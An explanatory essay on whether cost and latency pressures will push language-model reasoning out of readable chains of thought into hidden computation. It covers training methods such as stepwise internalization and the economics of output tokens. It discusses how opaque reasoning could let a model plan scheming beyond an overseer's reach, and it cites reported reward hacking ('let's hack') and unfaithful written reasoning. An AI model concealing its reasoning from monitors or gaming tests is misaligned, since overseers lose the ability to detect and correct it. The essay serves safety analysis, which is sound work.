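# Will cost, latency and distillation push AI reasoning out of written text and into model weights?

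## What does it mean for reasoning to move from text into the weights?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits the chain of thought with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the past two years. Developers can also read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour. But every written step takes time and money to produce, and a research field has developed around getting models to reason without writing the steps out. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists lower cost and faster answers among the advantages. If this approach succeeds on hard problems, a model might be able to plan a deception without writing anything an overseer could read.

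### One multiplication, done two ways

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new token takes one forward pass, in which the model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and sends them through a stack of layers. The layers transform these lists, called hidden states, by arithmetic with the weights, a much larger set of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same from one question to the next. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token it could write next. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text.

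To multiply 37 × 24, a model that reasons in writing might produce 37 × 20 = 740, then 37 × 4 = 148, then 740 + 148 = 888. Both partial products are already in the text when it reaches the sum, so no single forward pass has to do anything hard. A direct-answer model goes from the question to 888 without writing any intermediate steps. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) draws the same contrast with 12 × 3, and compares the direct answer to that of a person who has internalized a concept and no longer goes through the steps. Training a model to answer this way is therefore called "internalization".

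The phrase "into the weights" is shorthand. The weights hold a general procedure for multiplying, and the model does this particular calculation in its hidden states during the forward pass, which lasts a fraction of a second.

Researchers have observed a model using intermediate steps that it doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 internally: one path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a representation of Texas and then answers Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate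 step. Anthropic cautions that even on short, easy prompts like these, the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

### Three changes that look alike from outside

Suppose a new model writes half as many reasoning tokens as its predecessor and scores just as well. At least three different things could have happened, and people often confuse them.

One is internalization proper, in which the network keeps the same layers but training changes its weights so that steps it used to write now happen inside the forward passes that produce the answer. The limit on what one pass can compute stays the same, but the model uses more of that capacity. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unwritten step-by-step computation a model can do. The measure is defined so that it is unaffected by distillation (training one model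 on the outputs or internal states of another), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or length penalties (which make longer reasoning score lower).

Another possibility is that the designers have raised the ceiling. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of a token, so the 740 could pass from one step to the next as a list of numbers without ever becoming text. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times before a token comes out. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains the appeal of latent reasoning, which is that ordinary written reasoning collapses a rich hidden state into a single token after every pass and loses most of what the state contained. Long hidden reasoning of this kind is popularly called "neuralese." Hashim relays a press report that OpenAI used looping in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September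 2026. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that on mathematics and question answering, latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable than text, depending on the task and the monitor. But the monitor needs tools to decode the hidden states, because it can't read them as text.

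Or the text may merely have got shorter. "37 × 24 = 740 + 148 = 888" contains every step of the longer version, minus the commentary. No computation has gone anywhere. The trouble is that a length penalty counts tokens, and a model can satisfy it by cutting chatter, by skipping a step it can do silently, or by lapsing into a private shorthand. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a chain of thought from OpenAI's o3 that includes the words "disclaim disclaim vantage", and reports that "watchers" in o3's usage apparently meant human overseers. Reasoning like that is still in the text, but a reader may no longer be able to follow it. (Later OpenAI models up to GPT-5.2 wrote more legibly, according to the same essay, so the drift is at least partly reversible.)

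### From serial steps to readable scheming

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "scheming" for the behaviour of an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance of it at 25% if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme. The worry here is about opaque scheming, where a model plans the deception of its overseers without writing the plan in its chain of thought. There is an argument that present models cannot do much of this. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* lays out an early version, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, give the best-known one. It needs four premises:

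1. Deceiving overseers, at least on the scale that would matter most, takes planning.
2. Long planning takes many dependent steps, where each step needs the result of the one before.
3. In a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, a long chain of dependent steps must pass through text.
4. Overseers can read that text.

*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* argues that a successful takeover requires planning because it depends on particular actions that nobody would stumble upon. Training is also unlikely to instil these actions as habits, since it doesn't reward carrying out the first 1% of a takeover plan. But the essay concedes that a system far better than people at hacking might do enormous damage using simple heuristics, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

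Deciding to deceive also probably takes fewer serial steps than working out how. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* quotes a passage in which Carlsmith imagines a network with just under 10,000 serial steps per input and supposes that the decision to scheme takes at least ten of them, or around 0.1%. If ten is anywhere near right, the decision would fit easily inside a single forward pass. The plan probably would not, and *Thinking about reasoning models* says the same of powerful scheming.

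The argument concerns dependent steps, which need the result of an earlier step. In 37 × 24, a network can compute the partial products 740 and 148 at the same time, but it needs both before it can add them. Transformers do a vast amount of computation in parallel, and tasks are harder for them when the steps must happen in sequence. Planning may be such a task. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* estimates that a person needs more than 100,000 sequential steps to find a complex deceptive plan, because a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and the search takes minutes. That estimate is very rough, and the essay grants that a trained network might be far more efficient than a brain. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a firmer argument, citing a result in complexity theory that, under widely believed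 conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly chance. However, a particular deception could be much easier than the general problem if the model has met the situation many times.

The architectural premise is the most solid of the four. Inside a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. A result that appears near the top can reach the bottom again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. So the number of layers limits how many dependent steps one pass can perform. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* puts this limit at about 470 serial operations for Qwen3-235B, an unusually deep open model with 94 layers and about five serial operations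 per layer. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* estimates that a model that writes 4,000 tokens gets 400 times as many serial steps as one that only reads them, even if only one token in ten carries anything useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the limit precisely as "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of dependent computation that passes through no readable text.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that humans will be able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues argue that they can because models first learn language by predicting enormous quantities of human writing, and tend to keep using words roughly as people do. They conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand it "by default".

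*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses* gave its full set of assumptions only about a 20% chance of being true, conditional on AI that can automate all cognitive tasks arriving before 2030. Reasoning models have since made part of that picture real. *Thinking about reasoning models* observes that the chains of thought of models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain no traces of scheming in regular training environments. It now puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, an estimate that might have been 25% in 2022. The absence of traces is one of several considerations in that essay, and it is evidence against scheming only to the extent that a scheming model would have had to write something down.

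The three ways of cutting written tokens affect different parts of this argument. Internalization leaves the architectural limit in place but weakens the premise that long planning takes many dependent steps, because practice can turn a familiar chain of steps into a single learned one. Developers do not deliberately train models to plan takeovers, but they do train them on long projects and on predicting what people will believe, and it is an open question how much of a deception a model could assemble from those skills. Latent reasoning and looping weaken the architectural premise directly. With enough recurrence, a model could run a long dependent chain without writing any text, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures. Shortening the text affects neither premise. It may make the reasoning harder for an overseer to read,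 though plain concision does not.

### Reasoning written from need and reasoning written from habit

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its chain of thought. The model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning out, which they call the necessity to think out loud. Or it may have a propensity to write its reasoning out even when it could do the task without doing so.

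A large model that writes out its working for 37 × 24 probably doesn't need to. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 81 single-digit products instead of four, and an ordinary model without special training for the task would very likely need to write out its working. Whether a model needs to write therefore depends on the question, and it also changes as models get better at working silently. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the split between necessary and unnecessary writing with graded levels of necessity.

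Models' habit of writing out their reasoning, even when they don't need to, has been useful to overseers. *On Thinkish* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a reasoning model that cheated at coding tasks. A monitor that read both the code and the chain of thought caught 95% of the most common cheats, compared with about 60% for a monitor that saw only the code. The model often wrote things like "let's hack" in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of such success comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much comes from habit. Cheating on a coding test does not seem to require pages of working, so habit may well account for a good deal of the success here.

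Pressure to cut costs should first remove the reasoning steps that a model writes out of habit but doesn't need. Dropping them saves tokens without reducing accuracy, whereas dropping a needed step produces wrong answers, which training penalises. Once the habitual steps are gone, a harmless-looking chain of thought on an easy task is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model could have done any objectionable reasoning in its hidden states.

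### When the written steps are not the real ones

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had seen a different method inside the network. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no sign of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. *On Thinkish* describes two other tests. In one, researchers add a remark such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model's answer shifts, but its written reasoning never mentions the professor. In the other, they corrupt the chain of thought partway through, and the model sometimes still gets the right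 answer.

A model could therefore write 740 + 148 but reach 888 some other way. Its reasoning would already have moved out of the text, even though it still wrote out the steps and used as many tokens as before.

An overseer looking for deception can tolerate some unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought that misdescribes how the model did a sum may still reveal a plan to falsify a report. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats faithfulness as separate from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer required). Davies and Bearman likewise list faithfulness as one of five conditions for useful monitoring. Their first condition is that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.

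If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, at least some of its real reasoning must appear in the text, which puts some limit on how unfaithful the text can be. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough to reveal misbehavior, because the written reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating step is small enough to fit inside a forward pass.

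## What does written reasoning cost, and what would be saved without it?

Providers usually charge for every token a model writes, including reasoning the customer never sees. At September 2026 prices, 2,000 tokens of reasoning from a leading model cost about four cents, and at a plausible speed they take 25 seconds to write. The cost is small for one question but matters to a company that answers millions, and the delay matters when somebody is waiting for the reply.

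### Why writing is slow

A model can read a long question much faster than it can write an answer of the same length. All the question's tokens are available from the start, so the hardware can process them in parallel. The model has to generate the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2,000 passes in a row.

When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than doing arithmetic with them. Suppose a model needs 100 gigabytes of weights for every token and its hardware can read 8,000 gigabytes a second. Each token then takes at least 100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds, so the model can't write more than 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does the arithmetic.

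Providers spread this cost by batching, which means fetching the weights once and using them to produce the next token for, say, fifty customers at the same time. Memory limits how many customers can share a batch, because the hardware has to store more than the weights. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every pass, it keeps a set of numbers for each earlier token in each layer, called the key-value cache, and every conversation needs its own. If a model has 94 layers and stores 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes a number, the cache grows by about 0.19 megabytes per token. A short reply therefore needs little memory, but a 50,000-token chain of thought takes up 9.6 gigabytes, and ten of those need nearly as much memory as the weights in the example above. The hardware also has to read the cache on every pass, so tokens late in a long chain of thought cost more to produce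 than early ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and compares models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*.

### The bill for one reply

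Two formulas cover most of what follows:

cost = output tokens × price per token

delay = output tokens ÷ tokens written per second

Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. At that price, and at the 80 tokens a second assumed in the memory example (not measured for this model), a reply with 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer costs $0.044 and takes 27.5 seconds. Without the reasoning, the same answer costs $0.004 and takes 2.5 seconds, so the reasoning accounts for about 91% of both the cost and the time.

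The amount of money saved by removing written reasoning depends heavily on the model. At the top of the market, *Commodifying thinking* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At the low end, Willison (2026) reports $1.20 for OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, after a price cut in July.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Reply with 2,000 reasoning tokens | Reply without them |
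|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50 | $0.110 | $0.010 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $0.066 | $0.006 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $0.044 | $0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | $0.0026 | $0.0002 |

These figures leave out the input. That hardly matters for a short question, but an agent working on a large codebase rereads a great deal of text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Output made up only 2.5% to 3.6% of the tokens, depending on the reasoning effort setting, but 50% to 54% of the cost. Such an agent could therefore directly save at most about half of its bill by not writing out its reasoning. The actual saving would be smaller, because the output also includes the code and commands the agent has to produce.

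A model that charges $40 per million tokens would cost less to use than the $20 model if it needed only 200 reasoning tokens to reach the same answer. It would write 400 tokens in all, for $0.016, a little over a third of the $20 model's $0.044, and would still cost less at any price below $110 per million tokens. A customer who looked only at the price per token would therefore choose the model that costs more per answer.

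Written reasoning can be shortened a great deal without being removed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting still wrote out its reasoning but needed only about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each token cost roughly three times as much.

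These savings don't help if the shorter answer is wrong. The reasoning in the first example costs four cents. If it raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 95%, it pays for itself whenever a mistake would cost the user more than 80 cents. A mistake in a contract or a production database costs much more than that, but a bad film recommendation usually doesn't.

### Which uses can't wait

Price cuts don't shorten the delay from written reasoning. At Luna's price, 2,000 reasoning tokens cost about a quarter of a cent, but at 80 tokens a second, a phone caller would still wait 25 seconds in silence.

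At 80 tokens a second, a voice assistant that can pause for one second before it speaks has time for 80 tokens. A code-completion tool has to offer its suggestion before the programmer types the next few characters. If that gives it a third of a second, it can write about 27 tokens, and most of those have to be the code itself. A robot that chooses a movement ten times a second gets eight tokens per choice. For uses like these, the model has to reason inside the forward passes or not reason at all.

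Even here, designers can divide the work. A robot can have a slow model that plans in text and a fast controller that moves the arm. A voice assistant can say that it is checking something while another model works on the question. Only the fast part must work without written reasoning, and it has little time for elaborate planning.

Mathematical research, document review and overnight software projects can tolerate delay. They would also give a model the time and access to carry out a long deception, so delay creates the least pressure to drop written reasoning where opaque scheming would probably matter most. Delay matters more in long jobs when a person is watching. A coding agent that takes 100 steps and writes 500 reasoning tokens at each one spends more than ten minutes on reasoning alone, and its user would be glad to save most of that time. Some customers evidently pay for speed.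 Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that the faster version of OpenAI's most capable model was getting more expensive while the company slashed prices elsewhere.

Long reasoning slows down training as well as use, because in reinforcement learning a model writes out an attempt at each of a very large number of practice problems. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that rising evaluation costs probably go along with rising costs for this kind of training, and that both slow the cycle of trying out a change and seeing whether it worked. Developers could therefore want shorter reasoning even if no customer asked for it.

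### Cheaper tokens, and more of them

Whether the pressure from cost is growing or fading depends on which price one follows, and the published figures differ enormously.

The steepest declines are in the price per token of whichever model reaches a given test score. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* finds that this price falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. This measure leaves out how many tokens a model writes, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens and a very long chain of thought looks cheaper than it is.

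Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and about 12 a year on competition mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering is also close to 5, but it rests on 13 data points and its uncertainty range includes no decline. Better chips and stronger competition explain part of the fall, and the researchers estimate that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year.

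*The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, found a faster decline, with the cost falling by a factor of about 13 a year. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, they too counted tokens used as well as token prices, and they followed the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions at 81% accuracy for about $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later Luna matched that accuracy for $0.0004 each.

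At Luna's price after the July cut, that last figure, $0.0004, buys about 330 output tokens. If Emberson and Roodman used that price or a higher one, Luna must answer these questions with a few hundred tokens at most, including the answer. So a small model can now answer questions that people once considered very hard without writing pages of reasoning. Some of this may be an illusion, though. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* relays Epoch AI's warning that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and notes that costs fell faster on the tests that had no randomized elements to guard against this. The decline in cost also slows with time, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter two years later.

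The cost of using the best model available, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holder on their three benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, though the exact rates don't deserve much weight because only five to seven models ever held the record on each. Both trends can hold at once. In their example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much computation, achieving the record score costs ten times as much as before.

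In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices from across the market to estimate what customers pay per token for a given level of capability. The estimated price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. The decline came entirely from better models arriving at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly.

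Zhu also reported a result for the price of a completed task in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew it in the current one. The data aren't sufficient to determine whether that price rose or fell, mainly because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. This does not refute Emberson and Roodman. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in their study, and most customers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every month.

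If token prices for new models stay roughly level, as Zhu's figures suggest, the bill depends mostly on the number of tokens. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that the bill can rise because a model spends more computation on the same task, or because it takes on tasks that would take a person longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that longer tasks explain the rise. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their ability (those they finish half the time) for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not grown.

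If that is right, customers have little reason to demand silent reasoning on the hardest work. Suppose a task costs $1,000 when a person does it and $30 when a model does it. Halving the model's bill saves $15, which would be a poor reason to accept even a small loss of accuracy. Current training methods are also an obstacle. Epoch AI agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning has helped largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs, and adds that this training does not seem to pack more steps into individual forward passes. So with present methods, frontier models write much of their text because it makes them perform better.

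But developers compete with each other as well as with human labour, and a small difference in cost between models can decide a sale. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, was asked why companies that charge by the token don't let their models ramble. He answered that the cost and delay of a model that was always verbose would drive customers away. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) advertises Sol as outperforming rivals "with fewer tokens and at lower estimated cost". Comparison sites have also begun to report cost per task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* puts Sol at $1.04 per task, about a third of Fable 5's figure. Sol's lower output price explains only a 40% reduction, so it probably also used fewer tokens. A developer that could deliver the same quality with half the reasoning would have an obvious selling point, even with customers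 who could afford more.

### Ways to save that leave the text alone

Cheaper hardware lowers the price of every token without changing what the model writes. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than its 2016 P100. More efficient software also lowers prices. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency gains for an 80% cut in Luna's price and a 20% cut for the company's mid-sized model, Terra. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol had rewritten the low-level code that runs the models, and that this and related improvements reduced serving costs by 20%. That saving alone can't account for an 80% price cut, so the rest must have come from elsewhere, perhaps a thinner profit margin.

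Speculative decoding reduces the delay directly. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. This saves time because the large model can process existing tokens in parallel, as it does with a question, and fetching the weights takes the same time for five tokens as for one. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own. In the standard version, the rule for accepting tokens guarantees that the final text follows the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone.

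Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time, and each has an 80% chance of passing if the ones before it passed. The expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

The first term is the token that the large model always generates itself. Ignoring drafting time, the 27.5-second reply now takes about 8 seconds, and an overseer can still read all 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The gain shrinks when the text is hard to predict. It also shrinks when the provider already serves many customers in one batch, because the chip then has less spare computing capacity. Batching saves money but does little to shorten the wait, whereas speculative decoding mainly saves time. Epoch AI lists several other such techniques, including compressing the key-value cache, which eases the memory problem that long reasoning creates.

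A provider can also use written reasoning only where it helps, by routing easy questions to a model that answers directly and the rest to a model that reasons in text. If 70% of questions get the $0.004 reply and 30% get the $0.044 one, the average is $0.016, the same as for the more expensive but terser model above. An overseer loses the reasoning only on the easy questions, where there was least to see. However, it is hard to tell in advance which questions are easy, and a router that misclassifies hard questions as easy will save money but give bad answers.

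Reasoning models also write a lot that they could leave out. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a comparison from mid-2025, found that they used hundreds of tokens on average on questions like the capital of Australia. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, enough in some cases to cancel out their lower prices. The test was small, with five knowledge questions and six mathematics problems. On a problem about apples growing on six trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote 268, and both got the right answer. The shorter reasoning is terse and has almost no formatting, but it still sets up the equation, solves it and checks the result, and anyone who knows some algebra can follow it.

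At $20 per million tokens and 80 tokens a second, cutting 3,104 tokens to 268 saves 5.7 cents and 35 seconds. Removing the remaining 268 would save another half a cent and about three seconds. The two token counts come from different models, and harder problems need more working than this one. Still, more than nine tenths of the possible saving on this problem was available without removing any necessary steps. Developers can encourage shorter reasoning with length penalties or effort settings, though this pressure can also make the remaining text harder to trust.

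### Paying once instead of every time

Internalization has an economic advantage that none of these techniques can match, because a provider pays for written reasoning with every reply but pays for training only once. Developers already exploit this difference. *The Price of Intelligence* and similar studies measure only the resulting prices, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training computation can cut the computation needed per use by about one order of magnitude. So far, developers have mostly done this by training smaller models for longer or on a larger model's outputs, and these models can still write out their reasoning.

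The same calculation applies to training a model to skip the text. Suppose the extra training costs $10 million and removes all 2,000 reasoning tokens from each reply, and that the $20 price reflects what the tokens cost to produce. Each reply then costs four cents less, and the training pays for itself after 250 million replies. A popular assistant would get there quickly, while a specialised model might never do so. But if the developer has already trimmed the reasoning to 268 tokens, removing the rest saves only about half a cent per reply, and the training needs nearly 1.9 billion replies to pay for itself. The case for removing the text is strongest for simple questions that many people ask, and for uses where even three seconds is too long. This case also assumes that the model answers equally well without the text.

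## Can a model be trained to skip the steps it used to write?

A model can be trained to do long multiplication without writing out the steps. In 2024, researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only about 117 million weights, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with full written working, then removed the written steps a few at a time. With no written steps left, the model still got 99% of the products right. But multiplication follows the same procedure every time, and this kind of training has worked much less well on reasoning that varies from one problem to the next.

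### Learning from another model's hidden states

An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* in 2023, starts from the fact that a model writing out its working also produces a hidden state in every layer for every token. These states carry information about the intermediate steps, and a second network might learn to predict them straight from the question. The researchers used three networks, all based on GPT-2:

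1. A teacher learns to write the steps and then the answer. The researchers record its hidden states during the steps, which gives a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. They keep only a diagonal of this grid: the bottom layer's state at the first token, the next layer's state a little further along, and so on up to the top layer.
2. A student learns to give the answer without writing any steps. During training it receives the teacher's diagonal states, one in each of its layers.
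3. An emulator learns to predict those diagonal states from the question alone, so that the student can manage without the teacher.

The researchers then connect the emulator to the student and train the pair on questions and final answers only.

For 37 × 24, the emulator's lower layers would predict roughly the teacher's hidden states as it wrote 148, and the upper layers its hidden states once it had also written 740. The diagonal works because it requires little of the bottom layer and slightly more of each layer above. On four-digit multiplication, validation accuracy was 100% with the diagonal and 30% when the researchers used the states from the first reasoning token in every layer.

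Word problems posed a difficulty that multiplication doesn't, because the same working can be written in more than one way. If someone owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the working could be 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and each version leaves the teacher in a different hidden state. An emulator that minimises its squared error will predict a point halfway between the two, which matches neither. When the researchers let the emulator choose among several candidate states, accuracy on word problems rose from 11% to 20%. The routes a model might take through a hard problem differ by much more than the order of a sum.

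The joint training at the end raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the word problems from 9.4% to 21.9%, but it also made the hidden reasoning harder to interpret. Before this training, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards the words no longer made sense. Once training rewarded only the final answer, the network moved away from the human method it had started with.

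### Deleting the steps a few at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) presents a simpler method that works better, called stepwise internalization. It needs only one model. The model first learns to write its full reasoning. Training then continues on the same kind of problem with the first token of the reasoning deleted, then the first two, and so on until only the question and the answer remain.

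Let x be the question, z₁ to zₘ the tokens of the reasoning, and y the answer. Training begins by minimising

−log P(z₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

which means making the full reasoning and the answer as probable as possible, given the question. Once s tokens are gone, it minimises

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

This formula doesn't specify what the model should do in its hidden states. But the model still has to get the remaining text right, which requires the information that the deleted tokens used to supply.

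The number of deleted tokens rises by eight with each pass through the training data (an epoch). The formula is s = ⌊8t/T⌋, where s is the number of deleted tokens, t counts training steps, T is the number of steps in an epoch, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Every number in the training data is written units first, because carries move from the units upwards. For example, 37 × 24 becomes 7 3 × 4 2, the partial products 148 and 740 become 8 4 1 and 0 4 7, and the answer, 888, stays the same.

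| Tokens deleted | Question | Working the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 8 4 1 + 0 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 1 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 4 1 + 0 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 2 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 1 + 0 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 3 | 7 3 × 4 2 | + 0 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 4 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 0 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 5 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 4 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 6 | 7 3 × 4 2 | 7 | 8 8 8 |
| 7 | 7 3 × 4 2 | none | 8 8 8 |

After four deletions, 148 has vanished from the text. The model writes 740 and must then add 148 to it, so it has to work out 148 in its hidden states. After seven, it has to do the same with 740. Each stage requires only a little more silent work than the one before, whereas a model that trains on bare questions and answers from the start has to discover the whole procedure at once. (Coconut, a method for latent reasoning, borrows this staged schedule but puts hidden states in place of the deleted steps.)

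Removing eight tokens per epoch would eliminate the seven tokens in this example before the first epoch ends. The working for two nine-digit numbers is 246 tokens long and takes about 31 epochs to remove. With 808,000 training problems per epoch, the model sees about 25 million examples in that time.

Training tends to collapse when a token is removed, and Deng and colleagues needed two precautions to prevent this. One is to reset the optimizer, the software that adjusts the weights. It sets the size of each weight's adjustment partly from a running record of that weight's recent gradients, which measure how changing the weight would affect the error. Removing a token changes the errors abruptly, so the record no longer fits and the adjustments come out the wrong size. Deng and colleagues therefore clear the record each time they remove another token.

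The other precaution is removal smoothing, in which the training software sometimes deletes a few more tokens than the schedule requires. Without this, a model that performs well at the current stage can still fail when the next one starts, because it has never been trained without the next token. The number of extra deletions, o, has probability proportional to e^(−4o), so it is zero about 98% of the time. In the other 2% of examples, the model gets some practice at the next stage before that stage begins.

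When Deng and colleagues left out either precaution on seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell to zero partway through training and never fully recovered. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight. Deleting from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting from the start, probably because late steps depend on early ones and the model has only a few token positions left to compute them before the answer begins. Even with the full method, one of two nine-digit runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

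### Near-perfect multiplication, mediocre word problems

The table below shows GPT-2 Small's results on multiplication. "Direct training" means training on questions and answers alone, and the last column compares the speed of stepwise internalization with that of writing out the working.

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Direct training | Hidden-state distillation (2023) | Stepwise internalization (2024) | Written working | Speed-up |
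|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 6× |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% | 7× |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | not tested | 95% | 100% | 8× |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | not tested | 99% | 100% | 11× |

The 2023 method did reach 96% on five-digit numbers with GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, twice as many as GPT-2 Small. But its emulator added computation, so it ran at about 70% of the speed of answering directly. Stepwise internalization adds no components to the finished model, so the model runs as fast as one that answers directly.

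GPT-2 Small could no longer internalize all of the working on eleven-digit problems. A version that had internalized part of it still got over 70% right, and ran four times as fast as writing out all the working.

GPT-4, a far larger model, got only 4% of the four-digit problems right without written working, and none of the nine-digit ones even with it. The comparison favours GPT-2, because GPT-2 was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples and GPT-4 was given five in its prompt.

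Deng and colleagues also tested the method on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, where the gains were smaller.

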